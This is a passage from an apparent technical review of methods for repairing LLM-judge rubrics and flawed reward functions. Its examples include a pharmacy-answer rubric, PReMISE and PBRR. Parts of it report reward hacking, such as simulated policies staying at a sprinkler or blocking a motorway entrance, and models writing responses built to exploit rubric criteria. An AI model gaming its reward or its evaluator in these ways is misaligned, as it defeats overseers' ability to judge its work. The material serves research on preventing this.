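With ripple-down rules, an expert corrects an error by attaching an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer, which avoids a search for the faulty rule. The old rule stays unchanged, and the system considers the exception only when that rule applies. The system stores the case that prompted the exception, known as a cornerstone case. If the exception later gives a wrong answer, the expert compares the new case with the cornerstone case and picks a difference between them as the condition for a further exception.

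Suppose a team treats the referral requirement in clause 4 this way. A pharmacist reviews the answer about taking ibuprofen with food and attaches an exception that waives the referral if the user asks only how to take the medicine. That answer becomes the cornerstone case. Later, another user asks the same question but mentions black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The exception lets the answer pass without a referral, and the pharmacist disagrees. The symptom separates the two cases, so the pharmacist adds a second exception beneath the first that requires a referral if the user reports a sign of bleeding. The original ibuprofen answer still passes because its user reported no such sign.

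The expert never has to think about the whole rule set, and each correction is narrow. But an exception has no effect outside its own branch, so if clause 3 needed the same distinction, the pharmacist would have to add it there as well. After a few hundred corrections, the rubric would be a long tree of special cases that would be hard to read.

Cornerstone cases are useful even without the tree. The repair program that Weiss and Kulikowski describe let its users name a set of cases and reject any change that led to a wrong conclusion on one of them. A medicine team could do the same with answers where a mistake would be especially harmful. It would then reject a change that led to a wrong verdict on an answer about an overdose, even if the change raised overall agreement.

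### Applying these methods to rubrics

SEEK's counts can be applied to rubrics with little change. For each clause, the team counts the answers that the judge failed on that clause alone but experts passed, which are evidence for loosening it. The team compares this count with the number of answers that experts also failed for the same reason. An answer that the judge failed on two clauses doesn't count towards loosening either, because changing only one wouldn't change the verdict. The team should first remove disagreements caused by wrong labels or misapplied clauses, since SEEK treated every disagreement as evidence about the rules.

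The effect of an edit is much harder to predict in a rubric than in an expert system rule. Reducing the number of findings Rule 56 requires from three to two can only make it apply to more patients. Adding "where appropriate" to clause 4 of the rubric is meant to make it more lenient, but a judge might read the phrase as an instruction to look for reasons a referral would be appropriate, and fail more answers than before.

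An edit to one clause can also change how the judge applies the others. In SEEK, doctors recorded the patient's findings before the program applied any rules, so editing Rule 56 could not change whether a patient had swollen hands. A judge, by contrast, reads the clauses and the answer together. If an edit to clause 4 exempts routine questions from referral, the judge may also stop requiring the pregnancy warning in clause 3 for those questions, even though clause 3 hasn't changed.

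The team therefore can't calculate the effect of a rubric change from a record of dependencies, the way STALKER did for rule changes. It has to rerun the judge on all its stored cases, including those that concern only unedited clauses, and compare the verdicts clause by clause. If the judge's verdicts vary between runs, the team also has to rerun the judge with the old rubric, or it may mistake that variation for an effect of the edit.

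Checking each clause in a separate call would stop the wording of clause 4 from affecting clause 3, but it would take five calls per answer instead of one, and the clauses still wouldn't be fully independent. Webb notes that experts often write a rule too broadly because they expect a higher-priority rule to handle the exceptions. Clause 5 requires only that the answer address the user's question, which is acceptable because clauses 1 to 3 check the medical content. If the team loosened one of those three clauses, bad answers that clause 5 was never meant to catch could pass.

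## Rewriting a rubric from disagreement cases

The medicine team's revision set contains 10 disagreements that come from flawed clauses. To turn them into a better rubric, the team can follow these steps:

1. Group the cases by clause.
2. State what each faulty clause gets wrong.
3. Write several different edits that might correct it.
4. Run the judge on the selection set with each edit, and count the verdicts it corrects and the verdicts it spoils.
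5. Have an expert approve or change the wording of the best candidate.
6. Keep that edit in place while testing edits to the next clause.

OpenAI described an early version of this loop for content moderation in 2023. GPT-4 applied written moderation rules to examples that experts had labelled, and the experts clarified the rules where its labels differed from theirs.

Eight of the 10 cases involve clause 4, which fails sound answers to routine questions for lacking a referral. The other two involve clause 1, which requires any dose to lie within the leaflet's range. It passed answers that gave an adult dose for a child, because the leaflet lists that dose. Clause 4 is too strict and clause 1 is too lenient, so they need different kinds of edit.

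| Edit | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Require a referral only in listed situations | The list leaves something out |
| Widen | Make clause 1 cover the length of treatment as well as the dose | More good answers fail |
| Add an exception | Waive the referral for questions about how to take a medicine | The exception covers dangerous questions too |
| Add an example | Show the judge the answer about ibuprofen and food as one that passes | The judge copies superficial features of the example |
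| Split | Check warnings about pregnancy and about children separately | Each extra check can go wrong |
| Reweight | Make a missing referral cost fewer points | Other clauses can outweigh a serious omission |
| Delete | Remove clause 4 | Bad answers that only clause 4 caught will pass |

Reweighting is possible only if the rubric adds up points, which the medicine rubric doesn't do.

The old rubric agrees with the experts on 85 of the 100 cases in the selection set. If the causes are distributed as in the revision set, flawed clauses account for about five of the 15 disagreements, four from clause 4 and one from clause 1. These are invented results for four edits to clause 4:

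| Change to clause 4 | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Cases in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 4 | 5 | 84 |
| Add "where appropriate" | 1 | 1 | 85 |
| Exempt questions about how to take a medicine | 4 | 2 | 87 |
| Require a referral only in listed situations | 4 | 1 | 88 |

Deleting the clause corrects as many verdicts as the best edit, but it also passes five bad answers. The team chooses the list:

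- **Before:** The answer tells the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist.
- **After:** The answer tells the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist if the user mentions a possible side effect, an illness, a pregnancy or another medicine, or asks about a child. In all other cases the answer meets this clause.

The new clause fixes the case of the adult who asks whether to take ibuprofen with food, but it could give the wrong result if the adult has taken ibuprofen every day for three weeks. A pharmacist would want a referral because of the long use, but long use is not on the list, so an answer without a referral would pass. A pharmacist reviewing the wording might notice this gap without having seen such a case. If the pharmacist adds long use to the list, the team has to run the selection set again.

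The team then changes clause 1 to require a dose within the leaflet's range "for the user's age group". With the new clause 4 in place, this change corrects one more verdict and introduces no new errors, which brings agreement to 89.

The order of edits matters because one edit can change the effect of another. *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a rubric for marking student essays. The same change corrected 41 scores and spoiled 10 after one earlier edit, but corrected 7 and spoiled 23 after a different one. The researchers don't know how common such reversals are.

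The method proposes five edits to the rubric per round, each tightening, loosening or clarifying a distinction between scores. A small model trained on the effects of past edits picks one to test. The method accepts the edit only if fresh cases show, with statistical confidence, that it corrects at least 80% of the targeted errors and turns at most 8% of correct decisions into errors. Over five rounds, the method raised GPT-5 mini's exact agreement with human essay scores from 18.2% to 46.7%. The best competing method reached 24.1%, though other methods sometimes did better on short answers.

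The medicine team has too few cases for such a strict rule. Even if the new wording corrects all four clause 4 errors in the selection set, the true correction rate could be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 80% would require 14 corrections out of 14. The small sample is another reason to have a pharmacist review the wording.

### Learning from preferences, comments and ratings

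The medicine team works from pass and fail labels, but other kinds of human judgement can also guide edits. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CritiQ*, used preferences to find criteria for choosing good training texts. Experts compared 25 to 30 pairs of texts in each of three fields (code, maths and logic) and marked the better text in each pair. The method starts with criteria that a model extracted from research papers and improves them in rounds:

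1. One language model compares each pair using a single criterion at a time. It can abstain if the criterion doesn't apply.
2. Another model keeps the criteria that match the experts most often and replaces those that match least often.
3. It rewrites the criteria in between after reading about each mistake. A rewrite replaces the old wording only if accuracy on the labelled pairs doesn't fall.

The final judgement is a majority vote across criteria. On test pairs where three annotators agreed, it was right 87.3% of the time on average, compared with 76.0% for the same model without criteria. Without the rounds of revision, accuracy was 83.5%, so most of the gain came from good starting criteria and the vote. Putting all the final criteria into one prompt also lowered accuracy to 83.5%, which is another reason to check each criterion separately.

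Guo and colleagues found that rewriting an already refined criterion didn't always help and could overfit, although they give no figures. Overfitting is a risk because the method uses the same pairs to write and accept changes, and a criterion may judge only a few of them. Some of the code criteria that the method kept abstained on more than 60% of pairs. With 25 pairs, that leaves fewer than 10 judgements to support the criterion.

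Expert comments can identify what is wrong with an answer as well as which answer is worse. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) starts with comments that reviewers attached to particular passages of a document. A model drafts a rubric from these comments, then uses it to predict what a reviewer would write about each passage and lists the criteria behind its prediction. A second model scores how well the prediction matches the real comment. A third model then adds, splits, clarifies, merges or removes criteria, and the cycle repeats for 10 rounds.

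Across nine tasks, the average match on new documents was 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 after refinement. When the editing model was not shown which criteria had produced which prediction, the refined score was 4.78. This small difference supports keeping clause verdicts in the record of each disagreement. But a language model did all the scoring, and only two tasks used naturally occurring comments, on research proposals and student essays. In those two tasks, refinement added only about 0.2 points to the first draft's score.

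Comments are most useful for finding criteria that the rubric is missing. If pharmacists object to answers that leave a warning until the last paragraph, a team working on a medicine rubric would struggle to learn this from pass and fail labels alone, but a pharmacist could explain the objection in a comment.

*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) tests whether making several small edits to a rubric works better than choosing the best of several rewrites. It uses HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as correctness. The method divides a rubric into sections. In each round, one model describes what works and what fails in each section, another proposes edits, and the search keeps the best versions so far, including earlier ones. The comparison method, repeated sampling, has a model write up to 15 new versions of the original rubric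 without a critique and keeps the best.

The original rubric's scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, averaged across six judge models. Local edits raised this average to 0.674. Repeated sampling reached only 0.546 at its best setting, slightly below the original. Acharya and colleagues measured these correlations on the same 400 answers they used to choose among versions, so the 0.674 is probably too high. That overlap can't easily explain the gap between the methods, since they chose the versions for both on the same data.

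SPLICE also lets a team freeze sections that no edit may change. The medicine team might want to freeze clause 2, on serious interactions. However, a frozen clause can lose its effect when the text around it changes. Acharya and colleagues showed this by adding a frozen rule to a prompt for classifying film reviews. The rule told the model to escalate any text containing "film" or "movie", and following it lowered the accuracy score that guided the edits. The model obeyed the rule in 96.5% of cases before optimisation but only 66.8% afterwards, although the rule's wording hadn't changed. Versions with an editable rule did even worse.

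### Splitting, adding and pruning criteria

Two methods that write a separate rubric for each question compare models instead of using expert labels. They assume that a stronger model usually gives better answers than a weaker one, so a criterion that favours the weaker model is probably wrong. The comparison gives them some outside evidence about quality, which an editor working only from disagreements between judges does not have.

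In Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), the method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a model first writes criteria after reading eight sample responses. If more than two responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into more specific ones. RRD discards any new criterion on which the weaker model's responses score higher or that largely repeats an existing one, and it stops after a set number of rejections. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons between responses, the average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to 20.

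| Rubric | GPT-4o's accuracy on 350 JudgeBench pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% |
| Written after reading sample responses | 66.8% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% |
| RRD, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% |

Most of the improvement over having no rubric came from showing the model sample responses. Splitting and filtering added about 3 points, and adjusting the weights added another 3.

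RRD's rule for splitting suits a rubric that ranks responses, but it would be a poor guide for oversight. If 98% of the medicine assistant's answers contain a safe dose, clause 1 does little to separate them, but the team still needs it to catch the 2% that don't.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) alternates between adding and pruning criteria. To find criteria to add, a model looks for requirements in the question that the rubric doesn't cover. It also writes deliberately bad responses that the rubric may fail to penalise, and a response that meets every criterion so that a reviewer can look for what is still missing. For each criterion, the pruning stage then subtracts a weaker model's pass rate from a stronger model's. If the stronger model passes 80% of the time and the weaker one 95%, the gap is −0.15. *Rubricon* removes a criterion if this gap is below −0.10 or if a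 model judges that an evasive or weak response could meet it.

The pruning test might find the fault in clause 4 of the medicine rubric without any expert labels. A weak model that ends every answer with "consult your doctor" would always meet the clause, while a stronger model that refers users only when necessary would often break it. Pruning would then delete the clause, but the clause needs a narrower condition instead.

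Tkachenko and colleagues report that Rubricon's scores matched those from experts' rubrics 9% better than did the best alternative in a group that included RRD. Training a model with Rubricon's rubrics also gave 4.5% better performance on HealthBench than training with RRD's. Both comparisons suggest that pruning is worth including, but it doesn't remove the dependence on a stronger model. If that model has a flaw, such as a tendency to write long answers, criteria that reward the flaw will remain.

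### Selecting for preferences and closing loopholes

A rubric can predict people's preferences well and still be easy to exploit. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats poor prediction and exploitability as separate faults, each with its own repair. A model listed the differences between preferred and rejected responses in 1,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then merged these differences into rubrics of 20 criteria.

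The original rubrics favoured criteria on which two responses often differed, regardless of which response people preferred. Length, for example, often differs within a pair, but people may prefer the longer response only half the time. The repair scores both responses on each criterion and keeps only the criteria on which the preferred response scores higher often enough. This raised judges' accuracy on new pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over the four datasets, three judges and two prompts. But the remaining criteria applied to fewer questions, and judges agreed slightly less when using them. The smallest judge did worse with the repaired rubric than with no rubric.

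The other repair is meant to make criteria harder to exploit. For each criterion, one model writes responses designed to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scores them from 0 to 10, and a separate model that can't see the scores decides which ones are exploits. At first, 46.4% of the attempts both scored at least 7 and counted as exploits. A model then edits the criteria, for example by limiting when a criterion applies, listing features not to reward, capping the score for certain faults, or adding examples of responses that should not pass.

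Roy and colleagues accept an edit only if it reduces successful exploits without lowering agreement between judges on development data. On the final evaluation, the rate of successful exploits fell to 36.0%, while Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between judges, fell only from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the constraint on agreement, the exploit rate fell to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488. The absolute exploit rates are uncertain because people confirmed only 72.7% of the responses that the checking model labeled as exploits.

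The acceptance rule doesn't test whether good responses begin to fail. An edit that lowered every score would also reduce successful exploits. The revised rubrics ranked responses about as well as the originals (65.0% accuracy on preference pairs before and 64.9% after), but the order of a pair stays the same if both responses lose two points. A team that uses a pass mark would have to check separately how many good responses now fall below it.

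### Turning a reward model into a rubric

A reward model has no written clauses, so experts can't look through it for a bad one. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a method developed at OpenAI that searches for a written rubric that produces similar preferences. One model proposes rubrics, and a judge uses each to compare pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning trains the proposing model to write rubrics that help the judge reproduce the reward model's preferences more closely. The proposing model also receives notes on what worked in earlier rounds.

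ARGO compares probabilities as well as which response wins. Its penalty for each pair is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reward model gives response A a probability p of winning and the judge gives it q, the penalty is

p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose the reward model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. A judge that gives A 60% receives a penalty of about 0.04, while one that gives it 30% receives about 0.39. The method therefore penalises a reversed preference much more than a small difference in confidence.

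Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on choices by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on choices by experts who knew OpenAI's rules better. The rubric for ordinary users put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy, with concrete results highly valued "even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and answering confidently. The experts' rubric favoured short, direct answers and penalised invented details and false claims to have done something. Some of these differences may have arisen because the two groups saw different questions and responses.

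An expert could read the line about minor inaccuracies and object to it before anyone trained a policy on that reward model. ARGO also showed that a reward model for web pages wrongly weighted appearance above function. In one comparison, it ranked the page with the better layout higher, even though that page's buttons didn't work.

The translation loses information, however. For ordinary users, the rubrics reached only about 76% accuracy on new pairs. If a judge using the rubric chooses a different response from the reward model on about a quarter of pairs, the reward model's scores may depend on features that the rubric doesn't mention. ARGO also writes one rubric for a whole field, which may average out different preferences about, say, legal documents and sales reports. And the judge interprets words such as "helpful" in its own way, so part of the agreement may come from the judge rather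 than the rubric.

A medicine team should therefore treat each line of such a rubric as a hypothesis. If a line suggests that the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, the team can write pairs of answers that differ only in confidence and score them with the reward model. Deleting the line from the rubric would not change the reward model. Sodhi and colleagues say it is also unclear whether training on an edited rubric would reliably remove the unwanted behaviour from the policy.

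### Common faults in revised rubrics

Rubrics tend to grow because each disagreement is a reason to add something. In an example from Yoshida and colleagues, refinement expanded a rubric for research proposals from five criteria to nine. Longer rubrics cost more to run and give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge is 95% accurate on each clause and its errors are independent, doubling the medicine rubric from five clauses to ten would cut the share of perfect answers that pass from 77% to 60%.

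One remedy is a fixed limit. Roy and colleagues allow at most 150 words per revised criterion, with no more than two clauses against exploitation. SPLICE can instead charge for length:

adjusted score = score − λ × (new length / original length − 1)

The length penalty applies only when the new rubric is longer than the original. If λ is 0.02, a rubric that doubles in length has to raise the score by more than 0.02 to be worth keeping. Acharya and colleagues set λ to zero in all their reported experiments, so they haven't shown how well the penalty works. ARGO provides some evidence that simpler rubrics work better. Its early rubrics for the expert group had many overrides and maximum scores, while later ones dropped most of these and matched the reward model better on new pairs.

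Edits can also make a rubric reject more answers, because it is easy to respond to a bad answer by adding another prohibition. AutoRefine counters this by pairing every new reason to fail with a reason to pass. As a similar safeguard, the rubric SPLICE produced for HelpSteer2 tells the judge to give at least 4 for correctness unless it can name a specific, central claim that is clearly wrong. The medicine team should track wrongly failed and wrongly passed answers separately, so that it notices a shift towards rejection.

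Another mistake is to write a clause that fits only one case. An exception for "questions about taking ibuprofen with food" would correct the original disagreement but leave the same fault for every other medicine. Pu and colleagues discard proposed rules that depend on a particular answer's wording before they test any edits. A team can also ask its expert to name two other situations in which the new wording should change the verdict. If the expert can't think of any, the case probably belongs in the record as an example rather than in the rubric as a rule. An edit can still be justified when few cases support it. Only two cases exposed the fault in clause 1, but any pharmacist can explain why children and adults need different doses.

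Double counting occurs when two clauses reward the same thing. Suppose a rubric gives one point for a safe dose, one for suggesting the user ask a pharmacist, and one for recommending professional advice. An answer that gives a dangerous dose but refers the user to a pharmacist gets two points, while an answer that gives a safe dose and no referral gets one.

RRD reduces this problem by giving less weight to criteria whose scores rise and fall together. If two criteria have a correlation of ρ, a third is uncorrelated with both, and all three have equal variance, RRD gives each of the correlated two a weight of 1 / √(1 + ρ) and the third a weight of 1. With ρ = 0.9, the pair gets 0.73 each, or 1.45 together instead of 2. The pair still outweighs the dose, so merging the two referral clauses would be better. In a rubric that requires every clause, duplicates don't add points, but they give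 the judge a second chance to fail a good answer for the same reason.

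## Correcting a reward function with a learned added term

A reward model has no clauses to edit, and retraining it on new data can disturb scores that were already right. A team can instead keep the old reward unchanged and train a separate model to produce a correction, g:

new reward = old reward + g

Adding a learned term g doesn't limit what the new reward can be, since the right g can turn any reward into any other. It saves labels only when g is simpler than the whole reward. For example, if a medicine team's reward model is wrong only about children's doses, g can stay at zero for everything else.

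Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a simple case in which the method needs far fewer comparisons than random sampling. Suppose a program has to choose one of 100 options. The old reward ranks option 1 first and option 100 second, but option 100 is actually the best and option 2 the second best. An existing program always picks option 2. A single comparison shows that option 1 is worse than option 2, so the method lowers option 1's score below option 2's. This solves the problem because option 100 now has the highest score. If the team compared random pairs, it would take 50 comparisons on average for option 1 to appear in one.

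At the other extreme, they used a neural network with random weights as the old reward, and their method failed to reach near-optimal performance even on a small grid task. They conclude that learning from scratch is probably better when nobody can supply an informative starting reward.

### Confining the correction to the errors

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), is for policies that act over many steps. A trajectory is the record of one run, and g gives a correction for each step. The correction for a whole trajectory, g(trajectory), is the sum of these, with later steps counting slightly less. PBRR divides the compared pairs into two groups: D⁺ contains the pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, and D⁻ contains the rest. It then chooses g to minimise

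L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ × average over D⁺ of [g(better)² + g(worse)²] + λ₂ × average over D⁻ of g(better)²

The three parts do different jobs:

- L_pref is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, applied to the old reward plus g. It makes the new reward fit the preferences.
- The λ₁ term keeps g near zero on both trajectories if the original reward ranked them correctly.
- The λ₂ term applies if the original reward ranked the pair wrongly. It keeps g near zero on the better trajectory only, so the cheapest repair is to lower the score of the worse one.

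Suppose the medicine team's reward model gives a score of 5 to answer A, which confidently recommends an adult dose for a child, and 3 to answer B, which gives the right dose. Pharmacists prefer B, but the model gives B only a 12% chance of being preferred. To increase that to 73%, g has to raise B's score relative to A's by 3 points. Three ways of doing this compare as follows when λ₂ is 0.1.

| Correction | New scores (A, B) | L_pref | λ₂ term | Total |
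|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise B by 3 | 5, 6 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 1.21 |
| Lower A by 1.5 and raise B by 1.5 | 3.5, 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Lower A by 3 | 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

All three fit the preference equally well, but they lead the policy to try different answers next. For example, suppose an answer C, which nobody has compared, scores 4. If g lowers A's score, C has the highest score, so the policy will try answers like C and the pharmacists can judge them. If g raises B's score to 6, the policy will copy B and may never try C.

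Lowering scores also makes sense because training pushes policies toward whatever the reward overrates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as a large overestimate of the true reward for some situation and action. But if the medicine model underrates short answers, the natural repair is to raise their scores. PBRR allows for this by setting λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺, so the penalties weaken and the preferences have more influence as correctly ranked pairs accumulate.

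The λ₁ term carries a different risk, because two scores can be in the right order even when both are wrong. In another of the researchers' small examples, the repaired policy beats the existing program but misses a better option. Each new comparison then agrees with the reward, so the method changes nothing and never finds that option.

### Choosing which trajectories to compare

PBRR needs a reference policy, which could be an older policy or one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

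1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy k times and the reference policy k times.
3. Get a preference for every pair that contains one trajectory from each, which makes k² preferences.
4. Train g again from scratch on all the preferences collected so far.

The trained policy shows what the current reward encourages, and the reference policy provides different behavior to compare it with. This contrast is useful in the grid task, where an agent is supposed to water tomatoes but a sprinkler square makes all of them look watered. A policy trained on the old reward goes to the sprinkler and stays there. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried a method that compared only this policy's own trajectories, the preferred ones passed more tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler. The correction therefore raised the reward for those few tomatoes, and the policy never explored the rest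 of the grid.

The reference policy waters three tomatoes in another part of the grid, so comparing it with the trained policy shows that the sprinkler is the mistake. But without the λ₁ and λ₂ terms, the correction raised the reward for those three tomatoes, and the policy learned to water only them.

The reference policy doesn't have to perform well. Replacing it with a policy that had random weights made little difference to the results, apparently because the random policy still visited situations that the trained policy didn't.

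### Tests in four simulated tasks

PBRR's main tests used four tasks in which optimising the original reward leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Fault in the original reward | What the policy learned | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saving money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
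| Controlling self-driving cars near a motorway entrance | Rewards average speed | Blocking the entrance so that traffic already on the motorway moves faster | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Staying at the sprinkler | 361 |

People wrote all four original rewards by hand, and a program simulated the preferences from the true reward using the Bradley-Terry formula. The main tests therefore did not directly cover repairing a learned reward model or using labels from real experts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting this many preferences from experts would have cost too much.

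They compared PBRR with five other methods:

- Keep the old reward but penalise the policy for straying from the reference policy.
- Learn a reward from scratch, asking about the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. This is online reinforcement learning from human feedback, or online RLHF.
- Learn a reward from scratch and also penalise straying from the reference policy.
- Learn an added correction using only L_pref, again asking about the most uncertain pairs.
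- Learn an added correction using only L_pref and also penalise straying.

The main experiment used three random seeds (independent runs) per method. After two reward updates, PBRR was well ahead of all five other methods in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, traffic control, it tied with online RLHF, so starting from the old reward had saved no labels by that point. By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every other method and beat the reference policy in all four tasks.

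Because three runs are few, the researchers later added six more per method, but they had to use fewer rounds in every task except the tomato grid. Across all nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round in every task except traffic control. No alternative was significantly better than PBRR after PBRR had received its first preferences.

The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate using trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward. They did the same for the methods that learn from scratch, so this shouldn't explain PBRR's lead. A real team wouldn't have those trajectories, though, and might do worse with either approach.

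Both the penalties and the choice of pairs contributed to the results. Using only L_pref made PBRR less stable and lowered its performance in all four tasks. The other correction methods, when given PBRR's full loss, matched its label efficiency only in traffic control. Removing just one penalty hurt only in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The λ₁ term mattered more in the pandemic task, and the λ₂ term mattered more in the insulin task.

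The insulin result is surprising because the λ₂ term favours lowering scores, yet the original reward in that task already scores good treatment too low because it is expensive. The term may help there mainly by limiting the size of the correction, whether or not the original reward was too high. PBRR also did better than the alternatives when the researchers made the other three rewards too pessimistic, though it needed more preferences on the tomato grid than before.

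Noisy labels are a bigger concern for a team that relies on people. On the tomato grid, a slight increase in noise had no effect on PBRR's performance, but doubling the noise reduced it. With doubled noise, a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

A repaired reward can also fail under longer training. When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for more steps than they had used during the repair, performance held up or improved in the pandemic and traffic tasks but eventually declined in the insulin task. The preferences could correct only the faults that policies had found during the repair, and longer training may have exposed others. The researchers recommend training the final policy for the same number of steps as the policies used in the repair, which avoids the decline but doesn't make the repaired reward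 safe to optimise without limit.

### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, the total reward lost by trying policies other than the best one. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so with four times as many rounds, the limit on average loss per round roughly halves. An earlier method that learns from scratch has the same limit, apart from constant factors, so the result doesn't prove that repair needs fewer labels.

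The theorem assumes that a trajectory's true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It applies to a version of PBRR with an extra check. In each round, this version identifies the policies that could still be the best and finds the most uncertain pair among them. If the uncertainty for the trained and reference policies is close to that pair's, it compares those two policies. Otherwise, it compares the most uncertain pair.

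The version in the four main tests skips this check because finding the most uncertain pair is impractical with complex neural-network rewards, so the regret theorem doesn't cover it. A separate theorem, which doesn't require the check, shows that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But this theorem assumes noise-free preferences based on how far each action falls short of the best one, while the tests used noisy preferences based on total reward. It also requires comparing every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies, and its guarantee is weak if the reference policy is random.

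### Residual reward models

The fourth alternative in the PBRR tests is a method that Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) developed for robots in *Residual Reward Models*. Their correction network takes the situation, the action and the old reward's value as inputs. They rescale the old reward to a standard size and limit g to between −1 and 1 at each step, instead of penalising large corrections. The limit prevents wild corrections, but it can also block a necessary one. If the medicine team used the same limit, g could at most bring answer A's score of 5 and answer B's score of 3 level at 4.

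The experiments used three kinds of starting reward: one written by people, one written by GPT-5 and one learned from demonstrations. Each was tested on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs each. The preferences again came from a program that knew the true reward. All three did better than PEBBLE, which learns a reward from scratch. On a task in which a robot arm presses a button, the starting reward was especially useful when some preference labels were wrong.

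| Starting reward | Success with 10% wrong labels | Success with 15% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (a different method that learns from scratch) | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Written by people | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The starting reward also reduced the number of labels needed. When the researchers cut the preferences per update from 50 to 5, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with written rewards stayed at 85% or above. The version that began with a learned reward performed poorly, probably because the demonstrations covered too few situations.

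A small test with people gave similar results. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons in total, and the corrected reward outperformed PEBBLE. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide, so some labels may reflect only that number.

The reward learned from demonstrations is the closest of the three to a reward model that needs repair. On the button task, Cao and colleagues compared two ways of improving it with preferences. Training the reward network further left the robot at 20% success, while freezing the network and adding a correction brought it to 100%. They attribute the failure partly to the sudden change in training objective. A reward model already trained on preferences wouldn't undergo that change, so the gap between the two methods might be smaller.

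This method worked well on robots but poorly in the PBRR tests. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the robots' starting rewards already led them towards the goal, for example by rewarding a hand for getting closer to an object, so people had useful trajectories to compare. A policy that stays at the sprinkler doesn't produce useful comparisons. Before choosing between the methods, a team could check how its current policy behaves, and add a reference policy if the behaviour is all bad in the same way.

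### Patches that only lower the reward

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, correct a learned reward model without preferences. Their model learns from demonstrations by compressing each situation into a short list of numbers, called its representation, and reconstructing the situation from that list. It gives a high reward, up to 1, to situations it reconstructs well. The model is supposed to reward behaviour like that in the demonstrations, but it sometimes gives high rewards to very different behaviour.

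The repair leaves the learned model fixed and changes only how representations translate into rewards. When a checker finds a situation that shouldn't receive a high reward, the method places a patch at its representation:

new reward = old reward − λ × S, limited to the range from 0 to the maximum

S adds up the effects of nearby patches, to a maximum of 1. With a single patch and a simple model,

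S = strength × e^(−distance² / (2 × width²))

Suppose the old reward is 0.8 everywhere, λ and the width are both 1, and the patch has a strength of 0.9. The new reward is 0 at the centre of the patch, 0.25 at a distance of 1, 0.68 at a distance of 2, and 0.79 at a distance of 3.

To write a patch, someone only has to judge that some behaviour scores too high. A patch can't raise a score, so it wouldn't help a medicine team whose model underrates short answers. Before accepting a patch, the method checks whether it would lower the reward for any of the demonstrations. If it would, the method narrows or rejects the patch.

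The main tests used five simulated movement tasks, with five runs each, and a checker that flagged any situation outside the range of values in the demonstrations. The policies received the patched reward in addition to the task's own reward. Patching had the highest average score in three tasks and beat the unpatched model in four. The largest gain was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the average rose from 3,974 (standard deviation 1,099) to 4,816 (standard deviation 594). With that much variation and only five runs, the gain could be due to chance.

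The comparison is also biased towards patching, because Malomgré and Simoens chose the best version of the patches for each task using the same scores they compared. The two largest gains were in Ant and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but all five levels of patch strictness the researchers tried averaged below the unpatched model on both tasks. In Swimmer, one version with no margin around the demonstrated range cut the average score from 342 to 36 because it suppressed too many situations near the demonstrations. A test that checks only whether the demonstrations are protected can miss this kind of damage.

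Other experiments used patches to impose new rules. In a simulated corridor shared by eight robots, patches cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. At the same collision rate of 0.90, robots trained with patches completed more of their task than those trained with a penalty for each violation (3.83 against 3.03 to 3.63, depending on the penalty).

Patches were much less effective when the rules conflicted with the demonstrations. On a version of Ant with limits on speed, tilt and hip movement, about 78% of the demonstrated situations broke at least one rule. Patches reduced violations only from 88.4% to 80.2%, though the task score rose from 2.89 to 5.22. Checking the rules at every step cut violations to under 2%, but the score fell to between 0.20 and 1.72. Most of these runs completed only about half of the planned training.

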